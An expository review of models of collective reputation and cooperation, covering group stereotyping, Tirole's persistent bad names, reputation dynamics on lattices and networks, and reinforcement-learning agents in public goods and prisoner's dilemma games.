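
A bad report can follow a defector only if listeners know who the defector is. Outsiders often know only which group someone belongs to, so they judge each member by what they have heard about the others. Economists call the result a collective reputation. In 2015, for example, regulators revealed that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests. Bachmann and colleagues estimate in *Firms and Collective Reputation* that the scandal cut the annual sales of other German carmakers by 34.6%.

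### A group of ten with one defector

Suppose nine members of a group always help outsiders and the tenth never does. In each round, every member has one chance to help an outsider and one chance to receive help. When someone helps, the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 2, so g = 1. The outsiders are discriminators who make no mistakes, but they can judge members in several ways.

| How outsiders judge a member | Cooperators receive help | The defector receives help | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
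|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the member's own record | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| By the record of one random member | 90% | 90% | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Half the time each way | 95% | 45% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| As bad if anyone in the group is bad | 0% | 0% | −1 | 0 |

When outsiders judge the group by one random member, the nine cooperators lose only a tenth of their help. The bigger problem is that the defector gets as much help as they do without giving any. If a second member starts to defect, that member saves 1 but lowers everyone's chance of help from 90% to 80%, so each member loses 0.2. The new defector still gains 0.8 overall, while the other nine lose a total of 1.8.

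In a group of n, a member who helps an outsider gets back only 1/n of the benefit to the group's reputation. Helping therefore leaves the member better off only if b/n > c, or equivalently g < 1/(n − 1). For a group of ten, g must be below about 0.11.

### How much group judgement cooperation can withstand

Outsiders can also combine the two methods. If they go by the group a share p of the time and by the member's own record otherwise, a cooperator's chance of getting help is higher than a defector's by 1 − p. Cooperators do better than defectors in the same group only if (1 − p)b > c, which simplifies to

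p < 1/(1 + g).

Outsiders can therefore judge a member by their group up to two-thirds of the time when g = 0.5, half the time when g = 1 and a fifth of the time when g = 4.

Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024), in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, studied a population of two large groups in which everybody plays the donation game with everybody else. An observer forms a stereotype by judging one random member of a group and applying the verdict to all of them. At g = 0.5, with stern judging and public reputations, discriminators could keep out defectors if they judged people individually, but not if they used stereotypes 67% of the time, which fits the limit above.

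Stereotypes can still increase cooperation in a population made up entirely of discriminators if people share their views of groups more widely than their views of individuals, because they then disagree less about who deserves help. If they share their views of individuals more widely, stereotypes reduce cooperation.

Stereotyping can spread even where it does harm. If checking somebody's record takes enough effort, discriminators who rely on stereotypes earn more than those who check. The stereotypers take over, and defectors then replace them. Kawakatsu and colleagues also found that a population could go on stereotyping after checking became easier, even though its members would have earned more by judging individuals.

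In one model, higher temptation to defect encourages stereotyping and also makes cooperation less able to withstand it. Stewart and Raihani (2023), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, found the opposite effect in a model where people judge groups from their own experience. Typical attitudes stayed positive towards groups of up to about 50 members when the benefits of cooperation were high (g = 0.05), but only up to about ten when they were lower (g = 0.25).

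A sudden rise in temptation was still harmful. When the benefit of help fell from 5 to 2.5 times what the helper gave up (raising g from 0.25 to 0.67), positive stereotypes could turn negative if people kept grouping others as before.

### Why a bad name can outlast the people who earned it

In that example the benefit of help stays low. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, showed that even a brief rise in temptation can do permanent damage. In each period of his model, employers meet a different agent, such as a supplier or an official. They can give the agent a valuable job or a lesser one in which cheating does less harm. Some agents are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists. Employers may discover that an agent has cheated before, but they cannot tell how long the agent has been working. An agent with a clean record may therefore be honest,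 new or lucky.

Let G be the gain from cheating, x the chance that an employer discovers past cheating, and V the value to an agent of being trusted for one period. Let δ be the weight that agents give to the next period, allowing for the chance that they will have left by then. If employers trust agents with clean records, opportunists stay honest as long as

G < δxV.

If employers trust nobody, a clean record is worthless and opportunists cheat. Both situations can be stable under the same conditions.

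To see how a group moves from one to the other, suppose 40% of agents are honest, 40% are opportunists and 20% always cheat. Each period, 10% leave and similar newcomers replace them. Let G = 3, V = 10, x = 50% and δ = 0.855. Employers trust an agent with a clean record only if the chance of honest behaviour is at least 80%.

1. At first, opportunists are honest. Cheating would gain them 3 but cost them 4.3 on average in lost trust. An agent with a clean record is honest 88% of the time, so employers trust such agents.
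2. The gain from cheating rises sharply for one period, and every opportunist cheats. It then falls back to 3.
3. These opportunists go on cheating. Employers may discover what they did anyway, and in this version of the model further cheating doesn't make discovery more likely.
4. Employers fail to discover half of them, so a clean record is now weaker evidence. Even if all new opportunists were honest, an agent with a clean record would behave honestly only 60% of the time in the next period. The figure would not reach 80% until the twelfth period.
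5. New opportunists would have to stay honest for 11 periods before anyone trusted them. Cheating during that time is worth about 17 to them today, and the trust they might lose later is worth at most about 6. They cheat too.
6. Later newcomers face at least as long a wait, so they make the same choice. After 44 periods, fewer than 1% of the original agents remain, but employers still trust nobody.

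In general, if employers would withhold trust for T periods even under the most hopeful assumptions, newcomers cheat when

G(1 + δ + … + δ<sup>T−1</sup>) > xδ<sup>T</sup>V/(1 − δ).

The brief rise in temptation causes the first wave of cheating, and the group's bad name makes the cheating permanent. If employers could recognise newcomers, they could judge them separately, and trust could return as the older agents left. Albert and Rusch used inherited reputations to limit defection, but here newcomers inherit other people's bad name and have less reason to behave well.

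In Tirole's example, a short crackdown doesn't solve the problem. Opportunists would go back to cheating even after four periods of strict enforcement, because employers would still take too long to trust them. Tirole stresses that he has not proved that corruption generally rises more easily than it falls.

### Favouring one's own group

People usually know more about members of their own group than about outsiders. In the model of Masuda (2012), in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, donors know the personal reputations of people in their own group but only the group reputation of everyone else. There are infinitely many groups, each so large that no single member can affect its reputation. Cooperation then requires

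r > c/b, or r > g/(1 + g),

where r is the share of meetings that take place within the group. A lone defector saves c in every meeting but loses b only in meetings with insiders, because outsiders judge the group as a whole. The share of meetings with insiders therefore has to pass the same threshold as the chance of recognising a lone defector.

Whether members also help outsiders depends on the assessment rules. Members of all groups can help one another if observers apply simple standing or stern judging to dealings between groups. Insiders then condemn a member who refuses to help an outsider with a good reputation, because refusing would damage the group's reputation. But if insiders excuse these refusals, members may help only each other, and the average payoff falls from b − c to r(b − c). When Masuda required observers to use the same rule for every kind of meeting, only full cooperation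 was stable.

Nakamura and Masuda (2012) showed in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* that favouritism does not require a double standard. In their model, everybody uses the same rule and ignores group membership when deciding whom to help. Members of a group share their opinions of individuals with each other but not with other groups. Observers in different groups make separate mistakes, so the groups come to disagree about who is good, as individuals do under private assessment.

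With an error rate of 1%, members think well of 99% of insiders under both stern judging and simple standing. They think well of only half of outsiders under stern judging, but of about 97% under simple standing if half of all meetings are within groups.

Under stern judging with many groups, the condition for cooperation is the same as before, r > g/(1 + g). With only two groups, cooperation can withstand more temptation. If half of all meetings are within groups, the limit on g is 2 instead of 1. Simple standing keeps out defectors when errors are rare, but unconditional cooperators can invade if g is below (1 − r)/r.

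### When breakdowns of trust are public

Trust between two populations can fail even if bad names attach only to individuals. *Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) models people who live for two periods, young in one population and then old in the other. Young people meet old people from the other population and play a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1 + g, R = 1 and P = 0. The loss from being the only one to cooperate varies between people, from 0 to 1.

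A share π of people are honest and cooperate with everyone except known cheats. The rest are opportunists. Anyone who defects against a cooperator gets a public mark, and nobody cooperates with that person again. Old opportunists always defect because they have no future to protect. Young ones may cooperate to keep a clean record so they can exploit a trusting partner when they are old. That opportunity is worth more if other young people cooperate, so young people's expectations about each other can be self-fulfilling.

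When g is below 1, each share π of honest people leads to a single outcome. At g = 0.5, no young opportunists cooperate with unmarked partners if fewer than a third of people are honest, and all of them do if more than half are. When g is above 1, more than one outcome is possible if π is between one half and g/(1 + g), and all, some or none of the young opportunists may cooperate. At g = 2, this range is 50% to 67%.

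Li and Lukyanov conclude that when temptation is high, having more honest people can reduce cooperation. This happens if people switch to expecting defection, or if the population starts at the intermediate outcome. But the model's equations imply that the intermediate outcome is unstable, so it is better understood as a tipping point. At g = 2, if 55% of people are honest, cooperation takes over only when people expect more than about 66% of young opportunists to cooperate. If 60% are honest, the tipping point falls to about 38%, which makes cooperation easier to reach.

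Clearing marks at random never increased cooperation in the model, because it let cheats escape punishment. But nobody in the model gets a mark by mistake, so the model leaves out one of the main reasons for clearing records.

### Cheaper judgement and mutual restraint

Judging people by their group saves the effort of tracking individuals, and the groups don't have to be based on fixed labels such as ethnicity. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) models people who judge others by the overall reputation of those who behave the same way and finds that this can support stable cooperation.

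Group judgement also gives members a reason to restrain each other. In the group of ten, a second defector would gain 0.8 and the others would lose 1.8 in total. A penalty slightly above 0.8 would deter that member, and the others would benefit if they gave up less than 1.8 in total to impose it. Saak (2012), in *Collective reputation, social norms, and participation*, found that firms whose members can monitor their peers may earn more with a shared reputation than with separate ones, because keeping customers' trust costs them less.

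Kimbrough and Rubin (2015), in *Sustaining Group Reputation*, tested how group members restrain one another, using a laboratory trust game where participants knew only which group their partner belonged to. When participants shared information about past dealings, good behaviour increased later gains from exchange and bad behaviour reduced them. The threat of punishment by their own group was enough to discourage bad behaviour. In a 2013 working paper on the experiment, they reported that this threat worked even though participants rarely carried it out, and that it encouraged early cooperation, which shared information then reinforced.

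Good behavior is harder to restore after a group has lost its good name. In another version of Tirole's model, customers judge a firm as a whole, and the firm fires workers it catches producing poor goods. Workers in a reputable firm have well-paid jobs to lose. If the firm's reputation collapses, its prices and the value of those jobs collapse too, and the threat of being fired may no longer deter anyone. The firm might then have to replace its entire workforce, including the honest workers, to regain customers' trust.

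## How clusters of cooperators wear away

On a lattice, players are grouped by who their neighbors are, rather than by a shared label, such as nationality, that outsiders may judge them by. In Segovia-Martin's simulations, blocks of cooperators could survive without reputations because players on the edge copied successful cooperators inside. Players who learn from their own payoffs instead of copying don't have this protection, so they have to rely on reputation.

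### How one defection affects the neighbours

In the model of Zhao and colleagues, 10,000 agents on a square lattice each play a prisoner's dilemma with their four nearest neighbours. The payoffs are R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + g and S = −g. Reputations run from 0 to 1 and rise or fall by a fixed step after each act. Nobody can refuse to play with a bad neighbour. Reputation affects only what agents learn from. If r is the average reputation of an agent's four neighbours, the agent learns from the reward

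(1 − r) × its own average payoff + r × its neighbours' average payoff.

A single defection can then spread as follows:

1. An agent defects and its reputation falls, which lowers r for all four of its neighbours.
2. Those neighbours now give more weight to their own payoffs and less to the payoffs of the agents around them.
3. Cooperating always lowers an agent's own payoff, so defecting becomes more attractive to them, and some of them switch.
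4. Their reputations fall too, which lowers r for their own neighbours, including the first defector.

The point at which cooperating stops being worthwhile follows from the payoffs. An agent that cooperates instead of defecting loses g in each of its games, whatever the neighbour does, so its own average payoff falls by g. Each neighbour gains 1 + g, but only in one of its four games, so the neighbours' average payoff rises by (1 + g)/4. Cooperating increases the reward if

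r(1 + g)/4 > (1 − r)g, which simplifies to r > 4g/(1 + 5g).

This condition would hold at any temptation if every reputation stayed at 1, giving the first defector reason to resume cooperating, and it would never hold if every reputation were 0. So falling reputations cause the collapse in this model when compared with a group whose members all keep good reputations. Compared with a group that has no reputations at all, falling reputations only remove a protection.

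### A square that loses its corners

A simplified version of the model shows where a cluster starts to break down. It assumes that every cooperator has a reputation of 1, that every defector has a reputation of 0, and that agents cooperate exactly when doing so raises their immediate reward. r is then the share of an agent's neighbours who cooperate.

| g | r must exceed | Cooperating neighbours needed, out of four |
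|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 0.42 | 0.54 | 3 |
| 0.47 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 3 |

Two cooperating neighbours are enough only while g is below 1/3, but three are enough at every temptation up to the model's maximum, g = 1.

Now take a five-by-five block of cooperators with defectors on every side. Agents inside the block have four cooperating neighbours, those along the sides have three, and those at the corners have two. Below g = 1/3 the block holds. Above it, the block disappears in five rounds:

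1. The four corner agents defect, leaving 21 cooperators.
2. The eight agents next to the corners have lost a cooperating neighbour. They are now down to two, so they defect as well, leaving 13.
3. The remaining cooperators form a diamond. The eight agents on its outer edge have at most two cooperating neighbours and defect, leaving a cross of five.
4. The four arms of the cross have one cooperating neighbour each, so they defect.
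5. The agent in the middle has no cooperating neighbours left and defects.

A larger block lasts longer but disappears in the same way, because its outermost row always has two ends. A straight edge with no ends would be safer, since every agent along it has three cooperating neighbours. But agents in the full model occasionally defect at random, and one defection on the edge leaves the agents on either side with only two cooperating neighbours.

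Below 1/3, blocks of defectors wear away in the same way. The agent at the corner of such a block touches two cooperators, which is enough to make it cooperate. Above 1/3, even a two-by-two block of defectors can survive among cooperators. The required reputation rises smoothly with temptation, but a small rise past 1/3 reverses which kind of cluster dissolves, so cooperation can collapse abruptly without an abrupt change in incentives.

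### Why the simulated clusters last longer

Zhao and colleagues' simulated agents could keep cooperating under more temptation than this example suggests. They could reach full cooperation up to g = 0.42 with every step size tested, and some runs still ended in cooperation near g = 0.47.

One reason may be that reputations take time to fall. With a step of 0.1, an agent's perfect reputation reaches zero only after ten defections. Until then the agent still raises r for its neighbours, who may go on cooperating long enough for it to return.

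The agents also learned to cooperate with fewer cooperating neighbours than the simple threshold requires. At g = 0.45, the threshold is three. In runs that ended in high cooperation, agents on average preferred to cooperate when they counted at least two cooperators, including themselves if they were cooperating. A defector therefore needed two cooperating neighbours, while a cooperator needed only one. With these preferences, the cooperators at the corners of the square would keep cooperating.

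This is probably because the agents also take future rewards into account. Cooperating now raises the count an agent faces in the next round, and in a cooperative population higher counts lead to better rewards. Nearly all agents preferred cooperation at counts of three or more, but the average hides a split at lower counts, where some had learned to cooperate and others to defect.

In runs that had the same payoffs but ended in defection, agents on average preferred to defect at every count. They had rarely met counts of three or more, so their estimates for those situations stayed close to the random values they started with. They had learned that cooperating among defectors lowers their payoff, but had almost no experience of cooperating among cooperators. This helps explain the bistability, since each outcome keeps agents from the experiences that would lead them to the other.

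### Regrowth from a surviving core

At g = 0.47, defectors multiplied early on whether or not cooperation later recovered. Cooperation recovered if at least one cluster of cooperators was still large enough to resist the defectors. Such a cluster grew along its edges and merged with others, a process physicists call nucleation. Small pockets of defectors still survived to the end. If the remaining clusters of cooperators were too small, they shrank and vanished.

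Clusters grew back much more slowly than they collapsed. In the failed run that Zhao and colleagues illustrate, the clusters had disappeared by step 100,000, while their pictures of a successful run cover 150 million steps.

The researchers also derived approximate equations that track how often two neighbours both cooperate, both defect or do different things. These equations predict hysteresis, which means that cooperation breaks down at one level of temptation but returns only at a lower one. If temptation rises gradually in a cooperative population, cooperation collapses at about g = 0.45. Lowering g to just below that level would not restore cooperation, because most agents would by then be surrounded by defectors with bad reputations. The simulations support this only indirectly, since the researchers varied the random starting conditions and did not raise and lower temptation within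 a single run.

### Why some populations recover

Recovery is more common in models where a good reputation also raises payoffs. Several of these models use a public goods game, in which each player organises a group with its four neighbours. Cooperators pay 1 into a common pot, the pot grows by a multiplier M, and all five members share it equally. For one defector among cooperators,

g = (1 − M/5)/(M − 1),

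so a multiplier of 2 gives g = 0.6 and a multiplier of 3 gives g = 0.2.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation assimilation mechanism for sustaining cooperation*, simulated 2,500 players with a basic multiplier of 2. A player's reputation depended on its own conduct and its neighbours' reputations, and players were more likely to copy neighbours with good reputations. Cooperation collapsed almost everywhere within ten steps. By step 100, a few compact clusters of cooperators were expanding, and by step 500 they had merged and taken over most of the lattice.

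This recovery relied on a bonus by which an organiser with a perfect reputation raised the group's multiplier from 2 to 4, cutting g from 0.6 to about 0.07. The surviving clusters therefore faced much less temptation than the population had at the start. When He and colleagues removed the bonus, everybody ended up defecting and had a reputation of zero, even though reputations still followed behaviour.

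When behaviour had no effect on reputation in the model, cooperation collapsed and never returned, while average reputation stayed near its starting level. So the collapse did not require anyone to get a bad reputation. When behaviour did affect reputation, larger changes per act made the early fall in cooperation smaller and shorter. The reputation system therefore limited defection in this model, although the test that cut the link between behaviour and reputation, too, removed good reputations along with bad ones.

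In *Dynamic Evolution of Cooperation Based on Adaptive Reputation Threshold and Game Transition*, Yue, Xiong and colleagues (2025) also let reputation change the game. Two players with above-average reputations play a version whose payoffs rise with their reputations, while two players at or below the average play an ordinary donation game. Mixed pairs play one or the other at random. Cooperators came to dominate from a random start in all three payoff settings shown.

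The researchers describe these settings as increasing temptation, but they actually increased the benefit of help. Raising it from 1.1 to 2 times the cost lowers g from 10 to 1, so the case they regarded as the easiest was the hardest. Cooperators could dominate even at g = 10, which is less surprising given that the ordinary game applies mainly to players with poor reputations. Two players with the highest possible reputation have T = R, so neither gains by defecting on the other.

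Reputation also counts directly towards a player's success in this model, alongside payoff. Cooperation dropped sharply once payoff made up more than about 40% of that success on a lattice, or 25% on a small-world network, where some links connect distant players. The exact threshold depended on how often mixed pairs played the better game.

### When a good name earns too little

A good reputation may not save a cluster of cooperators if it earns them too little. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Performance appraisal promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games*, divided part of each pot equally and the rest according to scores players received from their neighbours. With contributions multiplied by 3 and 75% of the pot shared equally, cooperators formed clusters within ten steps and then spread.

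When 95% was shared equally, only a few small clusters remained after ten steps, and no cooperators were left by step 1,000. The last cooperators had better reputations and scores than the defectors around them, but they did not earn noticeably more. Their clusters were also too small to have high earners in the middle for the cooperators on the edge to copy.

In further runs that gave reputation less influence on whom players copied, the outcome also depended on the network:

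| Share of the pot divided equally | Square lattice | Small-world network |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | cooperation dies out | cooperation dies out |
| 90% | cooperation falls, then recovers | cooperation dies out |
| 80% | lasting mixture | lasting mixture |
| 60% or 70% | everybody cooperates | everybody cooperates |

The 90% row shows how easily a recovery can fail. Shortcuts between distant players bring more defectors into contact with a small cluster before it can grow. In He and colleagues' model, where good reputations bring larger rewards, clusters on a small-world network formed more slowly under strong temptation but still recovered.

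Reputation can also help by directing players towards better examples. In *Inferring Reputation Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation in Spatial Social Dilemma Games* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2012), each player had its own fixed probability of considering its best-reputed neighbour, rather than a random one, as a model to imitate. Cooperators could then survive up to T = 1.14, compared with 1.066 under ordinary imitation. With the usual payoffs of R = 1 and P = 0, g rises from about 0.07 to 0.14.

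Cooperation fell early on but then rose again, because cooperators with good reputations attracted imitators before defectors could overrun them. Those cooperators were at the centres of clusters, with less reputable cooperators along the edges. A cluster may therefore have its newest members, with the weakest reputations, at the edges where defectors attack.

### How much one act should count

Feng, Han and colleagues (2024) found that changing reputations by a larger step after each act can hurt cooperation when temptation is high, even though defectors lose their good names sooner and new cooperators gain them sooner. They used the same payoffs as Zhao and colleagues on a small-world network where players had four neighbours on average. Players usually copied more successful neighbours but changed strategy at random in 20% of updates. A player's success was its payoff multiplied by its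 reputation, which ranged from 0 to 2.

Larger steps increased cooperation when g was below about 0.5 and reduced it when g was higher. At g = 0.1, they made both cooperators and defectors more successful, but cooperators gained more. At g = 0.7, they made both less successful, and cooperators lost much more. Feng and colleagues explain that when temptation is high, large steps quickly destroy reputations throughout the network, so the reputation system can do little to support cooperation.

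Multiplying payoffs by reputation probably makes this worse. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour out of four earns 1 − 3g. At g = 0.1 that is 0.7, and a reputation of 2 doubles it to 1.4. At g = 0.7 it is −1.1, and the same reputation doubles the loss to −2.2. A defector with a reputation of zero always scores zero. So when temptation is high, a good reputation can make neighbours even less likely to copy an exploited cooperator.

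This would explain why larger steps helped in He and colleagues' simulations, although g was 0.6 before any bonus. In those simulations, a good reputation increased what the group produced and did not multiply the cooperator's losses. The reversal at g = 0.5 therefore comes from one particular model and doesn't show that strong reactions to bad behaviour generally backfire when temptation is high. Even in Feng and colleagues' model, larger steps always increased cooperation in a snowdrift game, where cooperating is the better reply to a defector.

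Steps can also differ between people. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave extra credit to cooperators with poor reputations and took extra points from defectors with good ones. At g = 0.6, this raised cooperation among learning agents, although the benefit levelled off as the steps became larger.

### Learning rules that change the clusters

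The agents in that model try random actions more often when their reputations are worse than their neighbours'. This rule also increased cooperation, even when reputation had no direct effect on the agents' rewards. Agents with bad reputations had more chances to discover that cooperating worked, while those with good reputations defected at random less often. Reversing the rule, so that agents with better reputations than their neighbours tried random actions more often, reduced cooperation.

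The shape of the clusters depended on how much weight reputation had in the agents' rewards. At g = 0.5, a weight of 10% left small groups of cooperators among defectors. With 60%, the population settled into something like a checkerboard of cooperators with good reputations next to defectors with bad ones. A weight of 90% produced nearly full cooperation.

This pattern is possible because the game has S = P = 0. A cooperator with four defecting neighbours earns nothing whichever action it chooses, so even a small reward for reputation makes cooperating worthwhile. A defector with four cooperating neighbours gains 4g by defecting, while a single cooperative act would improve its reputation by at most three points out of 100. If S were negative, as in Zhao and colleagues' model, the lone cooperator would lose by cooperating, and the pattern would be harder to maintain.

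Zhao and colleagues found that cooperation at g = 0.42 also required agents to change their estimates slowly and weight future rewards heavily. Fast learners let the latest payoff override earlier experience, so a brief gain from defecting could undo a long period of successful cooperation.

*Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two conditions in which reputation stopped helping cooperation. When agents learned extremely slowly, their behaviour barely responded to reputation. When they valued the distant future almost as much as the present, the immediate advantage of a good reputation was obscured. Between these extremes, giving reputation more weight in the reward produced larger and more connected clusters of cooperators. The illustrated runs used weak temptation (g = 0.05), so they provide little evidence about strong temptation.

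Cooperation can also spread without large clusters. In *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol*, Xie and Szolnoki (2025) simulated agents whose learned choices depended only on their own previous action. With a multiplier of 2, nearly everyone defected when reputation was not part of the reward. When it made up 30% of the reward, nearly everyone cooperated, but the cooperators grew out of many small groups and did not form the large domains seen under imitation. Some agents kept switching between cooperation and defection, which kept their reputations middling. Losing one corner would matter less in such a population, because agents do not base their choices on their neighbours' actions.

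### Keeping defectors away from the edge

All the players described so far must keep dealing with their neighbours, however badly those neighbours behave. If players can restrict who takes part, cooperators can defend the edge of a cluster more easily.

In *Promoting cooperation by reputation-driven group formation* (Yang and Wang, 2018), only players with good enough records may organise a public goods group, though anyone next to an organiser can join. In one set of runs, organisers had to have cooperated in at least 60% of the last five rounds, and the multiplier was 3.5 (g = 0.12). Early on, most players were defectors who could not organise groups. Cooperators with good records then formed compact clusters, each surrounded by a layer of cooperators whose records were still too poor for them to organise groups.

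This layer protected the cluster because its members organised no groups for defectors outside to exploit. The members could still benefit from groups run by the established cooperators further in. The clusters kept growing until everybody cooperated.

When organisers needed to have cooperated in only 20% of recent rounds, no such layer formed. Many defectors could organise groups, and the clusters stopped growing, with defectors right at their edges. Cooperation was highest when a single recent defection disqualified a player, and a longer memory helped only while that remained true. For a 60% requirement, the best memory was two rounds, because with a memory of three, a player could defect once and still qualify.

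However, with a high requirement and a long memory, cooperators and defectors could coexist only within a very narrow range of multipliers, so a small change in payoffs could move the population from full cooperation to full defection. Yang and Wang assume that records are always correct. If they were not, one mistaken entry could stop a reliable cooperator from organising a group.

Players can also defend a cluster by warning one another. In the simulations in *Localised Reputation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toman and Yorke-Smith, 2021), agents move around, remember the last five defectors they met, refuse to play with them and ask nearby agents about others. When this gossip reached further than agents could move in a turn, the whole population quickly became cooperators. Otherwise, defectors could move away faster than news of them spread and take over completely. The size of agents'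 memories and the amount of information they shared made little difference.

Gossip in this model is always accurate. Toman and Yorke-Smith point out that if behaviour were less predictable, warnings might stop cooperators from playing with each other. On a lattice, that could be especially damaging at a corner, where a cooperator has only two cooperating neighbours.

Cooperators may also be able to move away from defectors. Zhao and colleagues cite a model by Fang and colleagues in which players use reputations to decide where to move, and cooperation can survive even in a sparse population. Leaving avoids the losses of staying, but it also takes a cooperating neighbour away from anyone left behind. In the square block above g = 1/3, a cooperator who left one of the sides would affect the agents next to it in the same way as one who defected.

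## Whether overlapping groups speed up the collapse

On a lattice, two neighbours usually play the same game whoever else is around, but in a family or a workplace, how two people treat each other often depends on a third. Most people also belong to several such groups at once. Du and colleagues modelled this with overlapping groups of three. They concluded that when temptation is high, these groups "intensify the transmission of negative reputation, accelerating the erosion of cooperation", but their results do not establish this because the same groups also played a harsher game.

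Researchers call an interaction higher-order if it involves three or more members and cannot be split into separate pairs. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, warns that drawing people as a group is not enough to make their interaction higher-order. The members must jointly affect each other in a way that the sum of the pairwise effects does not capture.

### Open and filled triangles

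The model builds on *Evolutionary games on simplicial complexes* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2021). The network grows one player at a time, and each newcomer connects to the two players at the ends of an existing link, which creates a triangle. Once the network is built, the program marks a share ρ of the triangles as "filled" and leaves the rest "open", without adding or removing any links.

In an open triangle, each pair plays an ordinary two-person game. In a filled triangle, the game between A and B depends on C. If C cooperates with both of them or defects on both, A and B play what can be called the aligned game. If C treats them differently, they play another game, which in the reported runs has the same payoffs as the ordinary one. With R = 1 and P = 0 throughout, the high-temptation setting is as follows:

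| Type of triangle | How C treats A and B | T | S | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | makes no difference | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Filled | differently | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Filled | alike | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A player's payoff on a link is the average over the triangles that contain the link, and the player's total payoff is the average over their links. Players can cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another.

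### How opinions change

Every round, a player's opinion of a neighbour, on the scale from 0 to 100, shrinks to 90% of its old value. It then rises by a step if the neighbour cooperated with that player, or falls by the same step if the neighbour defected. The size of the step is the sum of contributions from every triangle that contains the link between the two players.

Du and colleagues do not specify how much each triangle contributes. If each contributes one point, the opinion of a neighbour who always cooperates settles at ten times the number of triangles, where the gain equals the 10% that fades. The table shows what happens if that neighbour then starts to defect.

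| Triangles containing the link | Step | Opinion after long cooperation | After one defection | After seven defections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 24 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 80 | 0 |

A defection on a link in ten triangles therefore removes ten times as many points as one on a link in a single triangle. But the neighbour also had ten times as many points to lose, so the opinion still reaches zero after seven defections in every case. Most links are in few triangles anyway. If the network starts from five fully connected players, as in the original model, 500 players have 1,000 links and 505 triangles, so the average link is in about 1.5 triangles.

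Players consider copying only the neighbour they rate most highly. The rating is a weighted average of the player's own opinion of the neighbour (weight γ) and the average opinion held by the neighbours the two share (weight 1 − γ).

In the model, reputation affects only how likely someone is to serve as a role model. A defector with a bad name is less likely to be one, which should slow the spread of defection. Nobody refuses to help a neighbour because of a bad name, so bad opinions cannot set off the chains of refusals seen under image scoring.

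### What the simulations found

Du and colleagues simulated 500 players for 20,000 steps and averaged the results over five networks. When the aligned game was a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation held up much better if players relied on their own experience (γ = 1) than if they relied on the opinions of shared neighbours (γ = 0). Filling more triangles sharply reduced cooperation when players used these second-hand opinions, but cooperation stayed stable or fell mildly when they used their own.

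The claim about clusters comes from runs with γ = 0.2, in which second-hand opinions had most of the weight. The researchers tracked the share of triangles whose three members all cooperated with one another. In the aligned game with T = 0.5, this share was higher when every triangle was filled than when half were, but with T = 1.5 it was lower.

This measures cooperation and contains no information about reputation. It also exaggerates changes in cooperation, because a triangle counts only if all six acts in it are cooperative. If acts were independent, a fall in cooperation from 90% to 80% would cut the share of fully cooperative triangles from 53% to 26%.

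### A harsher game

The researchers do not state which ordinary game they used in the cluster runs. They present these runs as a follow-up to earlier ones with T = 1.2 and S = −0.2 in the ordinary game and S = −0.5 in the aligned game, so they probably kept those payoffs. If so, filling triangles changed the incentives as well as the groups.

Because each link's payoff is an average over its triangles, the effect on temptation is easy to calculate. Suppose that third players always treat the other two alike:

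| Share of triangles filled | Average g if the aligned game has T = 1.5 | Average g if the aligned game has T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| 100% | 0.50 | −0.50 |

A negative g means that a player loses by defecting on a cooperator, so filling triangles raised temptation in the runs where cooperation fell and removed it in the runs where cooperation rose. The third player in a triangle probably treats the other two alike most of the time, because in the model of Guo and colleagues, a player who copies a neighbour applies the copied action to everyone it is linked to.

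The same pattern appears without reputation. Guo and colleagues had players copy the neighbour with the highest payoff, and found that filling triangles could turn a population of defectors into one of cooperators if T was below 1 in the aligned game. In *Social norms and cooperation in higher-order networks*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar benchmark with 300 players. When the aligned game was a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell as they filled more triangles, whichever ordinary game they combined it with.

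The fall is clearest when the ordinary game favours cooperation. With an ordinary game of T = 1.2 and S = −0.2, Guo and colleagues found that defection dominated before they filled any triangles, so little cooperation was left to lose. These benchmarks show that the change in payoffs is enough to reduce cooperation, but they don't show that it explains all of the decline Du and colleagues saw.

The claim that filled triangles spread bad reputations has another problem. In the published equations, a player consults every neighbour it shares with another player, whether or not their triangle is filled, so filling a triangle gives opinions no new route. It also doesn't make the reputation steps larger, unless filled triangles contribute more points than open ones. Du and colleagues describe second-hand reputation as passing through several people, but in the equations players consult only their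 shared neighbours' first-hand opinions and never pass on what they learn.

### What the direct and second-hand comparison shows

Comparing direct and second-hand opinions gives better evidence about reputation, because γ changes while the payoffs and triangles stay the same. The comparison shows that the source of an opinion affects how much cooperation survives.

Suppose player A has two neighbours, B and C. B has usually cooperated with A but defected on others, so A's own opinion of B is 50 and the shared neighbours' average is 10. C has defected on A but cooperated with others, so A's opinion of C is 0 and the shared neighbours' average is 30. With γ = 0.2, B scores 18 and C scores 24, so A considers copying C. If A copies what C did to it, as in the original model, A will defect. With γ = 0.8, B scores 42 and C scores 6, so A considers copying B.

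In this example, C's good reputation among others does as much harm as B's bad one. Du and colleagues explain this differently, arguing that second-hand opinions respond more slowly when behaviour changes. But if a player starts defecting on everybody at once, its neighbours all lower their opinions of it in the same round, so any delay must come from players who treat some neighbours differently from others.

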